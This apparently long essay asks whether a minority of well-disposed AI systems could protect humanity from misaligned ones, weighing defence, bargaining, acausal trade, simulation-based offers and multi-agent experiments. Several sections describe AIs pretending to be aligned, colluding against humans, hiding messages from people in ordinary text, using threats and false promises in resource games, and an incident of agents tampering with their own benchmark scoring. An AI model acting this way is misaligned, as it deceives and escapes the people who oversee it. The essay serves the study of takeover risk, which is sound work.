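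### Would safety measures slow the defenders down?

The trouble with the American model is one example of how measures that make an AI safe can also make it worse at defending people. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that limits on what models may do give attackers an advantage, because attackers can use unrestricted models while defenders lack the best ones.

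If safety measures halved what each unit of defensive compute could do, k would double. Defenders who had needed 60% of the compute would need 75%, and those who had needed 90% would need almost 95%.

The law could also restrict defenders. A hostile AI can copy itself onto any computer it can break into, and it can pay people with stolen money. A law-abiding AI usually couldn't enter a stranger's computer to delete the copy, even if it knew where the copy was. Governments could give some AIs police powers, but then people would have to trust those AIs a great deal. But banks, armies and the public are more likely to cooperate with defenders.

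One commenter on Barak's post agreed that the vulnerable world hypothesis was probably false, and that things would probably be fine if power were spread widely and most superintelligences were aligned. But the commenter expected one project to have a large lead. They also thought companies that took care to align their AIs would fall a little behind those that didn't, so the most powerful AIs at any given time would be misaligned.

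Barak disagreed, arguing that companies have a good reason to spend more on alignment because customers will pay for AIs that reliably do what they are asked. This seems right for flaws that customers notice. But another commenter pointed out that an AI only pretending to be aligned would also seem very useful until it stopped pretending.

The need for strong defenders also creates pressure to build powerful AIs before anyone knows how to make them safe. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defence the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He thinks there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available. But he writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hopes companies will slow down.

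A misaligned defender narrows the defenders' lead in compute by twice as much as one that breaks down, because its compute moves to the other side. If the defenders hold 90% of the compute, they can cope with any k below 9. If systems holding a fifth of that share change sides, the split becomes 72% to 28%, and the remaining defenders can cope only with a k below about 2.6.

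## Could a weak minority bargain for human survival?

Well-disposed systems with 1% of the world's compute would probably lose a war against the systems with the other 99%, unless defence turned out to be far easier than attack. But they might be able to protect people without fighting. If the other systems would gain very little by killing humans, the well-disposed ones could offer them something in return for sparing people.

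### How much would they have to pay?

Suppose that sparing humanity means giving up a billionth of all the resources that AIs could ever reach. Greenblatt thinks the real figure is probably well below that. A group with 1% of those resources could cover the whole loss by spending

(1 / 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100) = 1 / 10,000,000

of what it holds. That is like someone with $1 million spending 10 cents. The others would want slightly more than their losses, or they would have no reason to agree, but paying them ten times as much would still be like spending a dollar.

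A group therefore needs much less power to pay for safety than to secure it by force. If attack and defence are equally easy, holding off everyone else takes more than half of the compute. A group that only has to pay, and is willing to spend a thousandth of its wealth, needs a millionth of the total.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives two main reasons why a misaligned AI might keep humans alive. It might care about them itself, or others who care about them might offer it something in exchange. The second reason could apply even to an AI that is completely indifferent to humans.

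The price of a deal could be far above the actual cost of saving humanity, though. Suppose the group would give up a tenth of its wealth to save humanity. That is 0.1% of all wealth, a million times the actual cost. Any AI that can kill everyone can also veto the deal. If there are 99 of these AIs and each holds out for 0.002% of all wealth, together they demand 0.198%, which is more than the group would give. The deal then fails, although all of them would have gained from it.

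### Would one good AI in ten be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this argument. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if people knew how to make one in ten AIs good, people could make a great many AIs and hope that the good ones "strike a deal for us". They think this could perhaps get humanity a tenth of the universe.

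They don't think anyone can make one in ten AIs good with current methods, and they argue that building more AIs wouldn't help. If each AI independently had a 10% chance of being good, 50 AIs would give a 99.5% chance of at least one good one. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, that would fall to about 0.005%. A thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals would be no better for people than one.

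Whether anyone can make good AIs is a separate question from what a few of them could achieve. The concession is about a good future, and a deal for human survival would require much less. If one in a thousand equally rich AIs wanted people to stay alive, those AIs could cover the cost with a millionth of their wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods are extremely unlikely to produce AIs that care about people in just the right way, but wanting people to stay alive seems less demanding than that.

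### Why wouldn't the others just take the money?

The payment is worth about a billionth of the total, but the group's property is worth a hundredth. The stronger AIs would gain about ten million times as much by robbing the group as by accepting its offer, so they need some reason not to rob it.

One possible reason is that a war to seize the group's 1% could destroy more than the attackers would gain. If it would destroy 3% of everyone else's resources, the others would do better to leave the group alone, but if it would destroy only 0.2%, they would gain about 0.8% by attacking. The group doesn't have to be able to win, but it does have to ensure that the others would lose more than they gained by defeating it. It could hide copies of itself, for example, or arrange to wreck its own computers if it were about to lose.

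The offer would also have to come at the right time, because a small offer, like a small motive, would do little while several AIs are still fighting for control. If a pandemic raised an AI's chance of gaining everything by one percentage point, that would be worth 1% of the total, which is all the well-disposed group owns. The bargain looks much more promising once the fighting has ended, or if the AIs avoid war altogether.

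A race to build industry would cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of two competing AIs, the one that paused alone for a month lost about 1.4% of the world's industry, so a group with 1% couldn't compensate it even by handing over everything it had. The rivals could avoid this loss by pausing together, and the group might do more good by helping them check on each other than by offering them money.

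### Who would enforce the deal?

Both sides would also have to keep their word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. This is a serious problem for contracts between humans and AIs, but less serious for a deal between AIs of similar ability, which may be able to punish each other.

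The bargain is also easier to enforce because most of what the AI would lose by sparing humanity comes from a delay at the start. Once the AI has accepted the delay and its industry has spread into space, killing people would gain it little more than one solar system, out of roughly 2 × 10^21 stars within reach. The well-disposed group could hold the AI to the bargain with small, regular transfers of resources that would stop if people were harmed.

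But under this arrangement, the other AI would have to accept its losses first and trust that the payments will follow. The group could pay part of the money in advance, but that wouldn't stop an AI that meant to take the money and kill everyone anyway. Each side would probably want to inspect the other's code.

### Would AIs with different goals unite against humans?

Some people hope to stay safe by playing misaligned AIs off against each other, since AIs that don't share our goals probably won't share each other's either. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the AIs would cooperate anyway, and gives several ways they might do it.

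Superintelligences might not even need to talk to coordinate. Two criminals who know each other well enough can tell the police the same story in separate interviews, even if they haven't agreed on an alibi, because each can guess what the other will say. A third criminal whom neither of them knows will tell a different story, even though nobody set out to betray him. Superintelligences might all arrive at similar methods of reasoning, because some methods work better than others. Each could then predict what the rest would do, while people could neither predict the AIs nor make themselves predictable enough to join in.

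AIs could also hide messages that only another superintelligence would notice in ordinary text. Or they could read each other's code, design a new AI to pursue a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand over their resources to it. This would solve the enforcement problem, because they would no longer have to trust each other.

The essay's simpler argument is that strong parties can talk to each other more often than a weak party can talk to them. Imagine that two rival empires reach the land of a small tribe, which offers to help one of them trap the other. The offer is good and the empires hate each other, but they constantly meet without the tribe to discuss trade and borders. Hints about the plot slip out, the trap becomes less likely to work, and the other empire makes its rival a better offer. By the time the tribe gets its next meeting, the empires have agreed to divide its land.

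One reader replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other, with local peoples on both sides, and that the choice of ally mattered. The Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. That is true, but the Pequot fared so badly that the comparison is not very reassuring.

Another reader thought developers could prevent conspiracies by running AIs as short-lived services that handle one request and keep no memory of it. An AI with a fraction of a second to check a hospital treatment plan has no time to plot with other AIs. This might work for simple services, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that has to keep track of its work for weeks.

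### Would one well-disposed member change the terms?

The argument that AIs would ally against humans assumes that none of the AIs cares about humans. According to the essay, any AI could include humans in the negotiations, but it would need a reason to. A well-disposed AI would have one, and it could negotiate as quickly as the others.

The plan to merge into a new AI shows how much difference it could make. Suppose the new AI gives a weight of 0.99 to the goals of the indifferent systems and 0.01 to those of the well-disposed ones, with both scored from 0 to 1. Killing humans would raise the indifferent systems' score by a billionth. If it would lower the well-disposed systems' score by v, the new AI spares humans when

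0.01 × v > 0.99 × 0.000000001

which means that v has to be more than about one ten-millionth. This is the same fraction as in the original bargain, because the new AI is in effect making the same trade inside its own head.

The other systems could leave the well-disposed ones out of the merger, but then they would have to fight them or live beside them. If fighting would destroy more than it gained, it would make sense for the other systems to let them in and spare humanity, which would take very little from them.

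A reader of the essay went further and argued that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition united by concern for human welfare, much as the Allies in the Second World War were united by democracy. On this view, the misaligned AIs would unite only in response, and would start fighting each other if they won. The comparison is imperfect, since the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. But the Soviet Union's role also shows that a coalition can protect people whom some of its members care very little about.

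### Could others hold humans to ransom?

If well-disposed systems are willing to pay for human lives, other AIs have a reason to threaten those lives. An AI that would otherwise have ignored people might threaten to kill them unless the well-disposed systems hand over a tenth of their wealth.

Compensation and extortion can look alike, but they differ in what the AI would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. If an AI would have built factories over our farmland anyway, it is asking for compensation when it requests money to build elsewhere, whereas an AI that takes hostages only because somebody will pay for them is committing extortion.

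The usual advice is never to give in to threats, because agents that don't give in are not worth threatening. But the refusal has to be extremely convincing. Suppose an AI would use a billionth of the total resources to prepare a threat, and success would bring it 0.1% of the total, the most the group would give up. The threat is worth making if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the group will give in. And if the AI misjudges the group, people could die while the group keeps to its policy.

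A fixed offer might work better. The group could announce that it will give an AI twice what the AI would actually lose by sparing humanity, and never more, whatever anyone threatens. An AI that would have killed people for resources would still gain by accepting, but a blackmailer would gain very little, since even the full amount would be only two billionths of the total. AIs would then try to exaggerate their losses, but the group could check those claims more easily than it could judge whether a threat was sincere.

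The minority's concern for humans might save them from an indifferent AI, but it could also expose them to a blackmailer, which might gain more by making humans suffer than by killing them.

### Could aliens pay?

The AI could also bargain with aliens. If it expanded through space, it might eventually meet some, and some of them might want to know what had happened to the species that built it. If they would trade for living humans, or for recordings of human minds, the AI would have a reason to keep some.

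Soares takes this possibility fairly seriously. When he tells people that they will die, he is often willing to add that an AI might sell their stored brain states to aliens. But he sees this as depending on the kindness of strangers after we have already lost, and it is not much like what most people mean by survival.

The payment would also be a very long time coming. David Matolcsi, whose own proposal involves different payers, thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have reached Earth. Even if they and the AI travelled towards each other at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by just a millionth a year would value a payment that far off at

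e^(−50) ≈ 2 × 10^(−22)

of its full worth. Only an almost perfectly patient AI would keep anyone alive for the money.

### What is acausal trade?

A stranger possibility is that humans in worlds where things went better could do the bargaining. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when an atomic-scale event has more than one possible outcome, each outcome happens in a separate branch of reality. People may therefore solve alignment in some branches and not in others, with no way to send anything between them.

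Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who can't communicate or affect each other, based entirely on what each predicts the other will do. It could work like this:

1. In one branch, people build AI safely and end up with a large part of the universe. In another, an AI that wants only paperclips takes over.
2. The successful people would give up some of their resources to save people in the other branch. The AI wants as many paperclips as possible, including in places it will never see.
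3. The successful people work out which AIs would spare humans in return for paperclips elsewhere. They make paperclips for those AIs and none for the rest.
4. The AI works out that they will do this. It concludes that there will be more paperclips overall if it is the kind of AI that spares humans, so it spares them.

Neither side sends a message or checks that the other has delivered. The trade works only if the AI is very good at predicting people it will never meet and cares about paperclips in other branches.

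The rarer success is, the more the successful people have to give up. If people succeed in a share q of branches, and sparing humans takes a fraction c of the resources in each failed branch, the successful people have to give up about c(1 − q)/q of their own resources. In the table, c is one billionth.

| Share of branches where people succeed | Share of their resources they must spend |
|---|---|
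| 50% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 250 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | Almost everything |

The successful branches are in the same position as a weak minority of AIs on Earth. Having 1% of the resources is again enough to bargain for human survival, which takes one ten-millionth of the resources.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) turned this idea into a concrete offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humanity succeeds, it should run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI just smart enough to take over the world.

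When a simulated AI takes over, the people running the simulation watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people alone. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets 10 real planets, while one that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

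An AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let p be the chance it gives to being in one. By sparing humans, it gains 10 planets if it is simulated and loses one if it isn't, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that spares humans for this reason keeps its promise even after it discovers that its world is real, because it has already changed its own code.

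Ten planets would be far too small a payment for an AI that hated delay, since a month's delay could lose it about 33 billion stars. Matolcsi acknowledges this and says the payment should rise to match the loss. He estimates that a year's delay would lose no more than one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would give up that much to save their friends and families.

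Despite the title, he doesn't think the plan depends on a trick, because people in luckier worlds would really be giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones.

### What do the critics say?

Matolcsi was replying to Soares, who had argued in 2022 that decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things. Soares pointed out that an AI cooperates to get more of what it wants, not because it likes cooperating, so someone who offers it less than half a universe can't expect half a universe in return. Greenblatt agreed, but thought that this didn't rule out trading for something that would take very few resources, such as human survival.

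In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares accepted that other branches could make an offer worth more than nothing, but doubted that they would be rich enough. He argued that being 20% confident that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20% of branches. Similarly, if you aren't sure whether a bridge can carry a lorry, it is probably strong enough in nearly all branches or too weak in nearly all of them. If humanity is on course to fail, success might take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, which would mean about 4 × 10^22 failed branches for each successful one. Even if the people in the successful branches gave away everything they had, each failed branch would get about a twentieth of a star.

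Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that the count should include tiny chance events from decades ago, which affected who was born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, then a single chance event before his birth could have changed the risk by about that much, which is far more than one part in 2^75. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if they came 50 years ago. But the earlier the branches split, the less the survivors resemble us, and the more doomed populations they have to choose between.

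Greenblatt suggested that this could work as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed could all decide that the winners will rescue the losers. If only one in 1,000 won, it would have to use about a millionth of its resources. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join an insurance pool with healthy people. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age 10, before he started smoking. He guessed that such insurance had about a 35% chance of mattering on his own views and 20% on Soares's. He agreed that kindness was more likely than trade to save us.

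Soares also doubted that the successful people could work out which AIs to give resources to. If only one in a million of the AIs they imagined existed anywhere, they would waste nearly all of what they gave. He changed his mind while he and Matolcsi were settling the terms of a bet, and now accepts that misaligned AIs should take such offers if the simulations are convincing, even when the simulators are very unsure which AIs exist. The simulators could also look for real aliens who were about to lose control of an AI, and make the offer to that AI.

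Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate so many copies of its earlier self that the real one would expect to be in a simulation that had nothing to do with saving humans. Matolcsi replied that the number of simulations matters less than what the simulators offer. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that only wanted planets would never make that trade, so it would be hard for the AI to offer more than they would.

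### Would anyone really pay, and would the AI believe it?

The researcher Wei Dai doubted that people alive today can bind their descendants to such a promise. He compared it to a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honour the promise if it involved only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai replied that even that fraction might seem like a lot to people who had a better use for every star. But the AI doesn't need to be certain that people will pay. If it thinks the chance is 50%, doubling the payment makes up for the doubt.

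A greater worry is that the AI might not take the argument seriously. Many shrewd people would never give up a real planet because of hypothetical simulators, and Matolcsi accepts that an AI could think the same way. The AI might also take such arguments too seriously. If it changed its plans for anyone who might be simulating it, it would also have to take into account simulators who wanted humans dead.

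Greenblatt also points out that sparing humans would demand the most from the AI during the takeover and soon afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. Matolcsi doesn't expect his offer to prevent deaths in the takeover itself, because a few planets are too little to sway an AI that thinks it might win the universe. He still thinks the argument is strong enough that nobody should put the chance of an AI killing literally everyone above 80%. That limit depends on a chain of guesses about minds and worlds that nobody can observe, so it seems safer to treat possible offers from distant civilisations as a modest reason for hope than as a reason to rule out any particular probability.

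### What would the bargain buy?

An AI that spares people in exchange for payment will choose whichever option is most profitable. Matolcsi would pay 10 planets for leaving humanity alone, with deductions for anyone the AI killed, and another 10 for improvements to life on Earth. But he would also pay 2 planets for a small free population, or for uploads alone. If keeping everyone alive earned the AI 8 planets more than keeping a few people but cost it 9 more, it would keep only the few. Whoever makes the offer has to set the differences between payments correctly, even though they can only estimate the AI's costs.

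Even a well-designed deal would probably leave people with one planet and no influence over anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard that as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humanity could have spread to other stars. Well-disposed systems with 1% of the resources could trade a tiny part of them for humanity's survival, but they couldn't expect to secure much more than 1% of the universe for it, because the other AIs would compete for the rest.

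## Can a small group of AI agents change how the others behave?

A minority that can't defeat the others or offer them enough to make a deal might still change how they behave by persistently acting differently. Experiments with people and with language models show that fairly small groups can sometimes do this, mostly when the others don't strongly prefer either behavior.

### How a quarter of a group can win over the rest

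In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

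In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and by the end only 6% of the other participants, on average, used the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The smallest committed group that can overturn a convention is called the critical mass. A quarter is enough, even though anyone who switches early will fail to match most partners, because people judge from a limited number of recent rounds. Suppose each person remembers the last 12 partners, which is close to what Centola and colleagues inferred from people's choices, and uses whichever name came up more often, choosing at random after a tie. If 25% of partners use the new name, about 1.4% of people will remember it as the more common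 one, and another 4% will remember a tie. Those who switch cause others to encounter the new name more often, so more people switch.

If a quarter of the group is committed, this continues until nearly everyone has changed, but if only a fifth is, it stalls when the new name makes up about 21% of choices. In the researchers' model, the tipping point is 24.3% for large groups, but they don't expect that figure to hold everywhere. For example, people with longer memories are harder to sway.

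### The same game with language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with groups of AI agents, usually 24 copies of one model. In each round, two agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents could usually see their last five interactions in the prompt, but they weren't told that there was a larger group.

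Groups of agents settled on a shared letter with all four models. With ten letters to choose from, groups using three of the models agreed within 15 rounds. Larger groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

When the only choices were Q and M, individual agents had no clear preference at first, but groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26 of 40. The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed record. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time. If it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage that grew as the game went on.

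The researchers then started groups in which every agent already used one letter, and added agents committed to the other. The table uses the counts from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
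| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a Llama 2 group, M was replaced only when the committed agents were no longer a minority. The low figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs and may partly reflect its shorter memory of three interactions.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that simulations using language models are still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently. This matters more when the models stand in for people, but it is still a good reason not to take these exact percentages too seriously.

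As a group of AI agents grows, it can become more likely to settle on a particular choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that for one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups choosing the same word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups got larger. For another pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. We may therefore learn little about what a group will choose by testing one copy of a model.

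### Who the minority can reach

Most of these experiments let any agent meet any other, but some real agents will probably have many more contacts than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents using choices extracted from four models. In the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were in random positions, and 35% when they had the fewest. A few AIs that many others dealt with every day could therefore have influence well out of proportion to their number.

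The strength of the others' views also matters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed agents a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which of two opinions they wanted to support. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The chance that an agent chooses A is roughly

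P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is a function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and 95% of the group supports B, so m is −0.9. An agent with a weak leaning towards A (h = 0.1) chooses A only about 4% of the time, so the group stays on B. An agent with a strong leaning (h = 1) still chooses A about 60% of the time, and a group of such agents soon returns to A.

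In one experiment, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 reversed its view on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, and the view stayed reversed after the stubborn agents left. But when 225 stubborn agents argued against renewable energy, a group of 50 went back to supporting it as soon as the stubborn agents left. In some other cases, fewer than 10% were enough to change a group's view permanently.

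De Marzo and colleagues also found that more advanced models tended to follow the majority more closely. But their prompt gave agents no arguments, no consequences and no memory of earlier answers, so an agent had little to base its answer on except the others' opinions. Agents with real work to do might follow the majority less.

A stubborn minority can also stop a group from reaching consensus. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model, while moving the average opinion only slightly. The effect was milder in two other models. A hostile minority might be able to block an agreement to protect people even if it couldn't win other agents over to its own goals, and a well-disposed minority might be able to block an agreement to act against people.

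Discussion can also lead a group to agree on false claims when it has no stubborn member. This happened reliably with half of the eight models in that study.

### When one bad member is enough

Shared-resource games come closer to testing real harm. In a common version called GovSim, four agents talk to each other and then decide how much to take from a resource such as a fish stock, which recovers if they leave enough. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of the four agents uncooperative, and it used tactics such as greed, threats and false promises. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 rounds.

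| Model | All four meant to cooperate | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

Greedy agents destroyed the resource fastest, while liars let it last longer. The weaker models often destroyed it even without greedy or lying agents, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in the original GovSim study also failed.

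One agent in four is the same share as in the experiment with people, but here the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. A simple game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) shows why. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. They can each take $15 every round indefinitely. If one takes $60 instead, only $15 remains, which doubles to $30, and the same agent can take most of that next.

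A single restrained agent among three greedy ones can't do nearly as much good, because even if it takes nothing, it saves only the $15 it would otherwise have taken. The study also found that the pool of money collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others. Human survival is probably more like the pool than like a shared name, because a few systems could do enormous damage even if the rest behaved well.

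### Does good behaviour spread?

A new name spreads because people eventually gain by matching it, whereas generosity often leaves the giver worse off. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each agent can contribute one unit or keep it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the agents. If everyone contributes, each agent ends the round with 2 units, compared with 1 if everyone keeps theirs. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit in a group of 4, and about 3% in a group of 64.

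If 16 of the 64 agents contribute, each contributor ends the round with 0.5 units and each of the other 48 ends with 1.5. An agent that copies whoever is doing best will stop contributing, even though this leaves the group worse off.

The researchers simulated 512 users who gave their AI assistants either selfish or public-spirited instructions and tended to copy users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and total earnings fell. A well-disposed minority could therefore have almost no effect if the others mainly noticed that it was getting poorer.

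Punishment can change which behaviour benefits an agent. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that punishment and learning from others could lead to cooperation across several models. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also cites work in which models steered a population towards cooperation by shaping beliefs and incentives. But a minority that has to punish others needs some power over them, so it is no longer relying on its example alone.

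### Would this help good systems more than bad ones?

Critical mass works the same way whatever the convention is. If a group of agents always used M, the habit would spread equally well whether M meant "leave people alone" or "take their farmland". A group of hostile AIs with many contacts would have the same advantage as a group of well-disposed ones.

More communication wouldn't necessarily help the well-disposed agents either. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) found that communication amplified whatever disposition an agent already had. Cooperative agents used it to plan together, while deceptive agents reassured the others and kept exploiting them.

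The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can organise harmful projects on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a committed minority persuaded the others to join. According to Passaro and colleagues, the attack grew out of an effort by about 1,200 agents at OpenAI to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark, in which they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The other agents' existing preferences are the main thing that could favour one side. In the Llama 3 groups, one committed agent could replace Q, but replacing M took six. If training gave most AIs a mild preference for protecting people, a small well-disposed group might restore that norm after it broke down, and a hostile group would have to be larger to overturn it. If training gave them the opposite preference, the hostile group would have the advantage.

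### Why a name is not like a goal

In the naming game, agents don't care whether they end up saying Q or M, as long as they match. We can see what changes if they do care by adding a bonus of v points for using the old letter. If a share p of partners use the new letter, an agent expects

- 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points from the new letter
- 100(1 − p) − 50p + v = 100 − 150p + v points from the old one.

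The new letter is better only when

p > 1/2 + v/300.

With no bonus, an agent should switch once it expects more than half of its partners to use the new letter. With a bonus of 60 points, it should wait until more than 70% do. With a bonus of 150 or more, it should never switch, even if everyone else has.

An AI that would gain a great deal by harming people may be in the last position. If every AI has fixed goals, they are all committed agents in the sense of these experiments, so five well-disposed systems could not win over 95 others with fixed, opposed goals.

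In an experiment that comes a little closer to this situation, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*) gradually changed what human participants preferred, so that they had to weigh their own preferences against the pressure to conform. Tipping points were predictable from measurable features of the group. But an AI with fixed goals would not come to prefer something new, as the participants did.

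Conventions might still protect people if most AIs had little to gain by breaking them. If sparing humanity takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, the gain from breaking a convention of leaving humans alone could be tiny compared with the value of keeping relations with other AIs predictable. The convention might then survive even among AIs that didn't care about humans, much as drivers keep to the same side of the road whichever side they would have chosen. It would stop protecting people once one AI was strong enough to do without the others' cooperation.

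## Would the well-disposed minority exist, and would it last?

A minority of AI systems can protect people, whether by fighting, bargaining or setting an example, only if some powerful systems are well disposed toward people. Those systems also have to stay that way for as long as people need protection, which could be a very long time.

### Why the first systems matter most

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he could see things going well if the "first N" extremely powerful systems cared about humanity or sentient life. He didn't say how large N had to be. He thought several such systems would most likely appear at roughly the same time, so one good system might not be enough. He also doubted that good early systems would make a good outcome last forever, because he thought governments and political systems eventually stop working. He didn't like the only long-run solution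 he could offer.

Early systems could help train later ones, fix software flaws and stockpile vaccines before anyone attacked. They could also guard the chip factories and data centres that a hostile newcomer would need.

A head start can also become a large lead. Suppose a well-disposed system and a hostile one start with the same amount of compute and double it every three months, but the hostile one starts six months later. The well-disposed system will always have four times as much. But ten hostile systems that start six months late and work together will have 2.5 times as much compute as the well-disposed one. An early start is worth much more if the first systems can stop people from building dangerous ones later.

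One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* said that people who expect very rapid progress worry much less about the second superintelligence than about the first, because the first would already have destroyed the world or made it permanently safe. Ryan Greenblatt replied that progress could be very fast but not fast enough for that. He thought there was perhaps a 55% chance that AIs could improve themselves explosively through better software alone. But even if they went from the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to superintelligence in six months, that could be enough time to win a war, so the second and third systems might matter a great deal.

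### Do more systems mean more protectors?

Suppose people build 20 superintelligent systems, each with a 10% chance of being well-disposed. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting at least one well-disposed system is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If all 20 turn out alike, perhaps because they are copies of the same model, the chance is still only 10%. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which four developers build five systems each and each developer's systems turn out alike.

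| Relationship between the systems | Chance that at least one is well-disposed | Chance that most are well-disposed |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent | 88% | Less than 1 in a million |
| Four groups of five, alike within each group | 34% | 0.4% |
| All 20 alike | 10% | 10% |

Variety among AI systems therefore helps with bargaining but not with fighting. A bargain may need only one protector with some resources, so people relying on a bargain should want the systems to be as different as possible. Winning a war usually takes most of the compute. If the systems are equally powerful and each is unlikely to be good, the protectors have a realistic chance of holding that much only if the systems tend to all turn out good or all turn out bad.

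Sutskever's condition is even more demanding if it means every one of the first N systems has to care. With five systems and a 90% chance for each, all five would be well-disposed 59% of the time if their outcomes were independent, and 90% of the time if they all turned out the same way.

Even if the systems aren't copies of each other, their outcomes can be correlated, because they all depend on how hard it is to make an AI care about people, which nobody knows. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is fairly manageable, giving each system a 19% chance of being well-disposed, and an even chance that it is very hard, giving each a 1% chance. Each system's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of getting at least one well-disposed system out of 20 is about 58%, compared with 88% if the outcomes were independent.

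### How similar will AI systems be?

The commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also argued that AIs will be far more alike than people are. The most powerful AI can copy itself until it runs on most of the world's compute. And if developers fail to align their AIs, they will probably all fail for the same reason. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that current methods can't make even one AI in ten good, every developer that uses those methods has the same problem.

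Another commenter replied that AIs from the same company would probably have similar values, but AIs from different companies could differ a lot. Companies increasingly train models on text that other models write for training, and they can choose that text to encourage particular values.

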